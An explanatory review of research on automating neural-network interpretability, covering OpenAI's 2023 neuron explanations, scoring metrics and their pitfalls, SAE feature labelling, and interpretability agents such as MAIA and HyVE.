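# How automatable is interpretability research? Evidence and disagreement

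## What is being automated, and what did OpenAI's 2023 experiment show?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program that underlies today's AI systems. Engineers train a language model rather than writing the rules it uses to answer questions. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs, but nothing indicates what each number does. A researcher can therefore inspect every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Safety researchers want to know because a model's outputs may not reveal that it relies on a biased shortcut or is deceiving its users.

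At first, people did this work by hand. They picked one small part of a network, gathered inputs that activated it, guessed what it did and tested the guess. In 2023, OpenAI argued that manual inspection could not handle networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and proposed having another AI model do the work. Researchers have automated more of it since then, but they disagree about how much of the rest will be automated.

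### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one number per token, called its activation. Most neurons have high activations only rarely, so the obvious way to learn what a neuron does is to look at the text where its activation is high. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, researchers found a neuron for words about moving on foot ("ran", "danced", "tiptoed"), one for "together" but only after "get", and one for breaks in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists these and several more.

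Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short description of such a neuron either leaves out some of its triggers or is too vague to tell the reader much.

One response is to describe features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes a dictionary that includes a feature for phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. The dictionary has 16 million features, too many for people to label by hand.

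A list of a network's neurons and features does not explain how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task inside a network. Explaining a circuit means showing what passes from one component to the next and what the model does with the result.

### Four jobs

It helps to split interpretability work into four jobs, since an AI model could be good at one and useless at another:

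- Describing parts: putting into words what a neuron or feature responds to.
- Designing experiments: choosing the inputs, or the changes to the network, that would tell rival hypotheses apart.
- Checking explanations: finding out whether a description is true, and how far anyone can rely on it.
- Deciding what is worth explaining: choosing the units, behaviours and questions that deserve the effort, and settling what would count as an answer.

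Describing a model's parts is the easiest task to automate because it consists of millions of nearly identical pieces. Deciding what is worth explaining looks like the hardest. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) conclude in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the hard parts of interpretability are "primarily conceptual" because researchers do not know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. If they are right, automating descriptions speeds up slow work but does not necessarily help with the difficult work.

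### Explain, simulate, score

On May 9, 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which set the pattern for later work. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was the explainer model, and GPT-2 XL was the subject model, the one being explained. Other researchers already had automatic methods for describing neurons in image models. The new elements were the scale and a way of grading free-form English descriptions without a human reader.

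OpenAI's researchers first ran 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For every neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which later reused the code, shows that GPT-4 received a few worked examples, then a long list of tokens, each on its own line beside its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase to explain the neuron, typically something like "color-related words" or "years, specifically four-digit years."

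GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It received the phrase and some text that had not been used to write it, but had no access to the neuron. It predicted, token by token, how strongly a neuron fitting that description would activate. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely these predictions matched the neuron's real activations, and called the result the simulation score. This is a sensible test, because an explanation is good to the extent that someone who has nothing else can use it to predict what the neuron will do.

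The measure of closeness is the correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the two lists of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The calculation subtracts each list's average from its entries, multiplies the resulting differences pair by pair and adds up the products. It then divides this total by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squared differences.

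Suppose an invented neuron has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 on the five words of "A dark storm brought rain", and a simulator given the explanation "violent weather" predicts 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. Subtracting that average leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the real values and −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 for the simulated ones. The products of the paired values add up to 52, and the squares add up to 48 and 62. Dividing 52 by the square root of 48 × 62 gives a correlation of about 0.95. The score is high despite the errors on "rain" and "dark" because the simulator predicted the large activation on "storm", which has the most influence on the result.

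A polysemantic neuron might respond to both storms and pianos. On the sentence "The storm stopped piano practice", its real activations are 0, 8, 0, 8, 0. Given the explanation "violent weather", the simulator predicts 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. The products of the deviations from the mean add up to 38.4, and the squared deviations add up to 76.8 and 51.2, which gives a correlation of about 0.61. That score looks respectable even though the explanation misses half of what triggers the neuron. If the test text had not mentioned pianos, the explanation could have scored a perfect 1.

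The choice of test text matters a great deal because a neuron that rarely activates may not activate anywhere in a random sample, leaving nothing to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore also scored explanations on a mixture, which *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes as ten excerpts for each neuron, five with top activations and five random. That test is small and weighted towards the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI said a score of 0.8 meant that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than saying the explanation is right.

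Correlation was also a substitute for something better. The researchers built a causal test, meaning an experiment that changes a component and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They overwrote the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token shifted. For comparison they froze the neuron at its average activation and measured the shift again. The score was then:

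1 − (shift with simulated activations ÷ shift with the neuron frozen at its average)

An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they preserve it no better than freezing the neuron would. This score takes far more computation than a correlation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers found that correlation tracked this score reasonably well and used correlation for most results. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which guards against GPT-4 writing phrases that help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a human.

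### Low scores

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, and OpenAI released an explanation and a score for every one. Pichat and colleagues report that the average score was about 0.15. That is low, since a correlation of 0.15 means the predictions account for roughly 2 percent of the variation in the real activations.

OpenAI counted "over 1,000" neurons with scores of at least 0.8. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that still treats OpenAI's method as the field's dominant framework, puts the share at 0.33 percent. Huang and colleagues found about 1,700 such neurons, a little under 0.6 percent. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting ones.

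Lee and colleagues partially reran the experiment and got a similar result. They had GPT-4 explain ten random neurons from each layer with the original prompt, and the average score was 0.12. But they used a weaker model as the simulator because they could not get the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply with larger subject models. OpenAI suspected that the two declines were connected and that later layers are harder to explain. The explanations also tended to be too broad, naming a general category when the neuron responded to something more specific.

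GPT-4's weakness as an explainer only partly accounts for the average score of 0.15. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but Pichat and colleagues note that the human explanations also scored low. If a careful person cannot write a phrase that predicts when a neuron activates, replacing GPT-4 with a better explainer will help only to a limited extent. The neuron may have no short description, or the simulator may fail to use a good one. The average alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

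### What raised the scores

The researchers found ways to improve the results, the most interesting of which was revision. They asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran those through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation based on the resulting activations. Proposing counterexamples was a small piece of experimental design, and the only point in the method where GPT-4 chose what to test.

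Stronger explainer models also got higher scores, though scores rose slowly with capability. But Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's score depended on the prompt format. It averaged 0.096 on random neurons with the original prompt, which contained a long list of tokens and activations. When they replaced the list with ordinary text followed by the most active tokens, it averaged 0.125, about the same as GPT-4's 0.124 on a smaller sample. The new format barely improved GPT-4's score. At least some of the apparent difference in ability between the two models was therefore due to GPT-3.5 performing worse with the original format.

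Neurons were also easier to explain in models that the researchers trained with different activation functions. An activation function is the simple formula that turns a neuron's combined input into its output. Changing it helps with an existing model only if the developer is willing to retrain that model.

The researchers also tried explaining directions, which are weighted mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They began with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. Then they repeated the cycle. In one layer, the directions they found this way had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht put 0.718 above the scores of roughly 98.5 percent of the neurons in the original results. Because the procedure searched for whatever the simulator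 could predict, a high score shows that a describable direction exists in the layer, but not that GPT-2 XL uses it. Still, like work on sparse autoencoders, the result suggested that neurons were the wrong thing to describe.

### What the authors admitted, and why they were hopeful

Some of the limits OpenAI listed arise because its method explains neurons in short phrases. A neuron may do something too complicated to describe that way. It may be highly polysemantic, or it may represent a single concept that people have no word for.

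A more serious limit is that the explanations describe only the text that activates a neuron, not how its activation affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on full stops. The network could be using it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences, but the explanation would be the same in either case. The method also doesn't examine the mechanism that makes the neuron activate, so an explanation may describe a correlation that holds in the test excerpts but fails on unfamiliar text. It also explains neurons one at a time, whereas the researchers eventually wanted to find and explain whole circuits.

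The method was also expensive. Lee and colleagues measured the original explanation prompt at about 2,300 tokens per neuron. Explaining all 307,200 neurons once therefore takes about 700 million prompt tokens, not counting simulation, even though the model was small by 2023 standards.

OpenAI was still hopeful about the project, which was part of its plan to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its main argument was that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because more capable models will write better explanations. The score also gave researchers a number to optimize, and machine learning is good at optimization. In the long run, OpenAI wanted models to form, test and revise general hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does, and it wanted to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after release. It said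 the techniques had a long way to go before they could reveal something like dishonesty.

The experiment's results reveal a gap in the argument from scale, though. Scores rose slowly with better explainer models but fell sharply with larger subject models. Since the models that most need explaining grow along with the models that do the explaining, progress depends on which trend is stronger, and in 2023 it was the decline from larger subject models.

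GPT-4 did only a small part of the work. It wrote the descriptions and carried out a fixed procedure for checking them, while people did most of the rest. According to the contribution statement of Bills and colleagues, Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, William Saunders came up with simulation and scoring, and Dan Mossing and Steven Bills ran many experiments to settle the prompts and parameters. Leo Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

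In 2026, Cammarata wrote that the project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That would be about 5,200 neurons, at least three times as many as scored at least 0.8, so even a much looser standard excluded nearly the whole network. He now blames old models and weak tools for much of the neurons' apparent lack of interpretability. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which he wrote with co-authors at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported neuron descriptions that let a judge model tell activating passages from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

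## How good are automatic descriptions of neurons and features?

OpenAI's average score of 0.15 in 2023 and Goodfire's 95 percent accuracy in 2026 come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much automatic descriptions improved. Much of the work in between went into changing how descriptions are tested.

Huang and colleagues took OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron explanations and read each one as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all text about the concept and on nothing else. Even these explanations had high error rates. In a causal test, the researchers also altered a neuron's activation to see whether the model would then behave as if the concept in the text had changed, and found little or no such effect.

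OpenAI had claimed less than this for its scores, and a single neuron may have very little effect by itself even if its description is right. But anyone who hoped to use the explanations to predict or control GPT-2 XL could not rely on the scores.

### Labelling features by the million

By 2024 many researchers had moved from neurons to SAE features, which meant labelling far more items. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI tools, built a labelling pipeline called Delphi. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested it on SAE features from two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

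They ran 10 million tokens of text through the subject model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens, and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe the pattern. They estimated that describing a million features this way would cost $200.

The description depends on which snippets the explainer model gets. If it gets only those with the strongest activations, as GPT-4 did in 2023, it writes a short, specific description that misses the weaker ones. If it gets snippets from the whole range, its description covers more cases but is sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest activations hides this trade-off, because the narrow description always scores higher on it.

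Scoring took the most compute. A simulator has to predict a number for every token, but an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore had a judge model answer yes-or-no questions. In their detection test, the judge reads the description and a snippet and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in the snippet. In the other main test, fuzzing, the judge sees a snippet with some tokens highlighted and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

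The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might activate on the word "the" only in legal documents, but be described as "the word 'the'". The judge would do well at fuzzing, because the right tokens are easy to spot, but badly at detection, because almost every snippet contains "the".

Paulo and colleagues had human raters grade 81 descriptions against the text to check whether the scores agreed with human judgment. The costs below assume 100 snippets per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge or simulator.

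| Test | What the model predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a snippet activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | The activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The cheaper tests therefore matched human ratings about as well as simulation did, or better. An even cheaper test used a small model to measure the similarity between the description and the snippet. It would cost about $50, but it matched human ratings less well, with a correlation of only 0.32.

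Even with the cheap tests, checking a description costs more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling 540 features of a small Llama model with a similar pipeline cost $5 for the descriptions and $45 for the scores.

On these tests, SAE features scored much higher than neurons. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, scored only slightly higher than those by the weaker Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as a human's. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores.

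### Random networks get good scores too

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a control experiment that makes high average scores harder to interpret. The researchers took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and made copies that had learned nothing by replacing the trained parameters with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions, labelled a sample of 100 features from each with EleutherAI's method, and compared the fuzzing scores.

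In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in small models. To check the test, Heap and colleagues also scrambled the input so that the same word looked different to the model every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the judge was not approving everything.

A network that has learned nothing can still have describable features, because it passes on information about which token it received, and a sparse autoencoder can pick that up. Many of the features from random networks activated on only one token or a handful of them. For such a feature, a description like "the word 'Tuesday'" is accurate and easy to write and check. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

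The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that anyone has found something the network learned, though it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong. Heap and colleagues recommend also running every such evaluation on a random network, and measuring how abstract the features are.

Paulo and colleagues had already built a causal test that partly addresses this concern. They strengthened a feature while the subject model was writing, then measured how much the resulting text helped a judge guess the feature's description. Real features scored higher than features from a random dictionary. But Paulo and colleagues randomised only the dictionary, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the subject model. The causal test might also pass Heap's control, but this result doesn't show whether it would.

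### Training models to describe neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, returned to describing neurons, partly to avoid the computation that sparse autoencoders require. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Each neuron got two descriptions because neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations.

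Their most effective trick was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, the candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron responded to the letters, but the explainer model had based the first description on the meaning of a word that contained them. If it had generated only one description, the wrong one might have ended up in the database.

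Choi and colleagues trained a simulator that needs little compute so that they could score dozens of candidate descriptions for every neuron. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a neuron's activation on each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10, given a description of the neuron. They trained the first version on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, many of them poor, then used it to pick out better descriptions and trained the final version on those.

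Choi and colleagues then trained the explainer model. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, used the simulator to pick the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce those directly. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 candidates per neuron, and they again used the simulator to pick one. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. They later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an explainer, and it scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

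One of the researchers also described 100 random neurons by hand, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. These descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.55, against 0.61 for the automatic ones. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions in two ways. The human wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer model wrote 25. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, so it may have been better at reading them. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but only by 0.38 to 0.34.

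Choi and colleagues' scores are far above OpenAI's, but they did not run GPT-4 as an explainer for comparison. In their setup, even GPT-4o-mini, which they had not trained, beat OpenAI's published average when given OpenAI's old prompt format. That setup used a different subject model and different text, so some of the gap does not come from better descriptions.

Humans did even worse in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post about SAE features. Interpretability experts' labels scored 58 percent, against 84 percent for EleutherAI's Delphi and 82 percent for an AI agent. The post suggests, as weak evidence, that the features themselves may be the bottleneck, since no label will fit a muddled feature well. But a language model judge may also give higher scores to labels phrased the way language models write, and the scores alone can't rule that out. It does seem clear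 that the agent's extra work didn't improve on Delphi's score in this test.

### What a neuron does

Transluce's descriptions, like OpenAI's, cover what triggers a neuron. But a neuron can have a confusing set of triggers and a very simple effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of this neuron does not mention John.

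Password cracking and the Gospels have little in common, so someone who saw only this neuron's triggers could reasonably call it polysemantic. But each neuron's output adds one fixed pattern to the model's running computation, and the neuron's activation only sets the strength and sign of that pattern. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

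One remedy is to have the explainer model describe a feature from the tokens that become more likely when the feature is amplified, instead of from the text that triggers it. These output-based descriptions predict a feature's effect on the output better than trigger-based ones do, and combining the two kinds gives the best results on tests of both triggers and effects. Output-based descriptions have also helped researchers find text that activates features they had thought never activated.

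Paulo and colleagues found a similar case among SAE features. One feature makes Gemma 2 produce words about reputation, but its triggers have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They argue that as models improve, describing a feature's effect on the output could work better than describing its triggers. Describing the triggers means approximating all the computation that leads up to the feature, which gets harder in a more capable model, while the effect may stay simple.

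But a feature's effect on the output can depend on the rest of the network. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that two features can activate on the same prompt but feed into entirely different later features, so that only one influences the answer. Giving a language model a list of the later features modestly improved its ability to predict which feature would change the output.

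Automatic descriptions can help find neurons that are useful for a practical task, even when nobody has labelled any examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text by combining the neurons' automatic descriptions, the text that triggers them and their effects on the output. Detection with these neurons generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

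### Goodfire's agents

Interest in neurons also revived because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of SAE features. This removed one of the main arguments for using SAE features.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents that could run experiments describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. They looked at what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. For neurons with several functions, *NeuronScope* (2026) instead uses several agents to split a broad description into separate meanings and refine each one against the neuron's real activations.

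The 95 percent figure came from the detection test against random text. The researchers also ran two other tests. In one, they switched neurons off, which damages the model's predictions, and substituted simulated activations, which repaired 73 percent of the recoverable damage. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is impressive because a description that only summarised the examples behind it would be unlikely to produce new text with stronger activations than all of them.

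The 73 percent applies only to extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the activations that matter. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. But this figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5 to 37.9 percent of their neurons, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's test. Descriptions that fit only the extremes would probably miss more of what those models are doing.

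The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what documents Goodfire had used and proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers mostly worry about how models behave in unusual situations, where descriptions that work only on ordinary text would fail.

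### What 95 percent accuracy means

The difference between a correlation of 0.15 and an accuracy of 95 percent doesn't measure progress, because the two scores come from different tasks. The correlation comes from predicting how strongly a neuron activates on every token, and the accuracy from answering yes or no about whether a whole passage activates it. Guessing gives a correlation of about 0 but an accuracy of 50 percent when half the passages activate the neuron. Telling a passage about storms from a random recipe is also much easier than predicting which word in the passage will activate the neuron, and how strongly.

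The 73 percent is closer to OpenAI's causal score. But OpenAI used a neuron frozen at its average as the baseline, while Goodfire looked only at extreme activations and measured against the damage that could be restored. Such choices can greatly affect scores. In Transluce's results, changing the simulator lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.38 with the same descriptions. A fair comparison would run the 2023 and 2026 methods on the same neurons, with the same text and the same judge.

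Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely activates. Suppose a neuron activates on 1 passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description to predict activation is right 95 percent of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on passages that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the neuron, and the judge correctly flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. Only 95 of the 5,090 passages it flags, or about 2 percent, activate the neuron.

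SAE features can activate even more rarely. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating text makes up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts for each feature, yet they tested their methods on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. If a feature activated on 1 passage in 10,000, the same judge would be right about only one in every 500 passages it flagged.

These figures depend on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. If it missed 10 percent of the activating passages but never raised a false alarm, it would still score 95 percent on a balanced test, and every flag would be correct. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this judge from the one whose flags are wrong 98 percent of the time, so evaluations should report the two error rates separately. They should also include near misses, which are related passages that do *not* activate the neuron. Random text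 contains few of them, and Choi and colleagues found in trials of their own tool that people steering a model need to know about them.

How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Someone searching a million conversations for the few that would activate a "deception" neuron would be overwhelmed by false alarms at these rates. Someone who can run the model can record the activations directly, without a judge, but may still need the description to understand what an activation means. For that purpose, the rarity of activations is less of a problem, but vagueness is more of one, because a description like "words in a sentence" would fit every activation without explaining what it means.

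## Can AI agents run interpretability experiments on their own?

OpenAI's 2023 method and EleutherAI's Delphi follow steps that people fixed in advance, whereas an interpretability agent chooses its own experiments on the subject model, runs them and revises its hypotheses. This should help with errors in one-pass descriptions, because an agent can look for counterexamples.

### MAIA

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) at MIT built MAIA, an early agent for explaining image models. They gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, a set of tools and a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to. GPT-4V wrote short Python programs to run the tools and received the results. It could find the 15 images in a standard collection that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, and edit existing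 ones. It could also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe what a group of images had in common. This was meant to limit confirmation bias.

Suppose the 15 images that most strongly activate a neuron all show people in bow ties. MAIA might test the hypothesis that the neuron detects bow ties by generating a picture of a dog wearing one and editing one of the original images to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. If the dog picture doesn't activate the neuron and the edit doesn't change its activation, the hypothesis is wrong, and MAIA might test formal portraits next. One published run similarly compares a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

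The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models. They compared its descriptions of the neurons with those from MILAN, an older system that labels the images that most activate a neuron in one pass, and from human experts, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. GPT-4 turned the descriptions into prompts for new images, and the researchers checked whether those images activated the neurons as the descriptions implied. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three models and were often about as good as the experts'.

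Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the researchers also made 85 synthetic ones from an object detector. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who could see what each neuron responded to preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 percent of the time, and to an expert's 53 percent of the time. But these neurons covered only simple concepts the detector could recognise, and real neurons may be much messier.

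MAIA also helped make an image classifier more accurate when backgrounds changed. The classifier had been trained on images of four dog breeds, in which each breed tended to appear against its own kind of background. MAIA tested 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs rather than the backgrounds. Using only those neurons raised accuracy on images with different backgrounds from 73.1 to 83.7 percent. A standard statistical method that chose 22 neurons from the same data reached 75.7 percent.

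MAIA still needed supervision. It drew conclusions from too few images and showed confirmation bias despite the fresh copy of GPT-4V. The image tools sometimes failed to carry out its instructions, and a better image generator improved its results, so the tools accounted for some of its limitations.

### An agent that explains circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, some of the same researchers later closely examined what it means for an agent to match human experts (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain six circuits that other researchers had already published. In the best-known one, GPT-2 Small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". The circuit consists of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

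The agent received a list of each circuit's components and 20 example prompts. It had to work out what each component did, but didn't have to find the circuits. One tool showed which earlier tokens an attention head takes information from. Another showed which next tokens a component's output favours. To test causal effects, the agent could replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed.

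In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. In the first results, this head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent listed five possible explanations, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever isn't acting regardless of the verb, and that it favours names near the start. It then wrote sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and doesn't work for companies. This is close to the description given by the original researchers, who called it a "name mover" head, which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

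The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. As a baseline, Haklay and colleagues gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it write its explanation in one pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did about as well as the baseline. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses.

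### Three pitfalls

The published answers may be wrong or incomplete, so an agent could lose points for a correct finding. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. This doesn't prove the label wrong for the original task, since a head may behave differently on other text.

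The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts, which the baseline couldn't do, but both got the same credit for the same conclusion. The matching was multiple choice, and one circuit had only two published descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation could match as well as a precise one.

The third problem is that Claude may have already memorised the answers. When the researchers asked about the Mary-and-John circuit, without experiments or web access, Claude listed the types of head, their roles and their exact positions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled some of these details. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during its analysis it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly didn't use the published terms. For another circuit, which tracks the contents of boxes, Claude said it did not recognise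 the task but still guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one.

To test how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit with randomly shuffled ones. Scores barely changed at first, then fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mix, so memory alone can't explain the scores. It is less clear why scores held steady at lower noise levels. The systems may have relied on memory, or they may still have been able to detect the real pattern.

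### Testing explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a published answer. Each system had explained the components and then sorted them into groups whose members supposedly do the same job. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two resulting shifts in the model's predictions.

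For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its group, and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score, a standard measure of how well something fits its group, is:

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The score is close to 1 if the head is much more like its own group than any other, and negative if it is more like another group. Averaged over all heads, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groupings scored between −0.13 and 0.07, and the baseline's between −0.09 and 0.02.

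The test covers only attention heads, and an agent that grouped them perfectly would get full marks even if it described every group wrongly. The test also doesn't solve the memory problem, because an agent that recited the published groups would score as well as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Where newer agents fail

Researchers can reduce the risk of memorised answers by building small models that implement a known program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 such circuits with 163 components. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and designs a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in all. The researchers ran HyVE with four different language models.

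| Model running HyVE | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits whose overall task it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% |

The three stronger models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. Human raters scored how well the hypotheses followed from the observations on a sample of 17 components, and these models averaged 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed. Claude's tests often missed part of the hypothesis, though its code usually ran.

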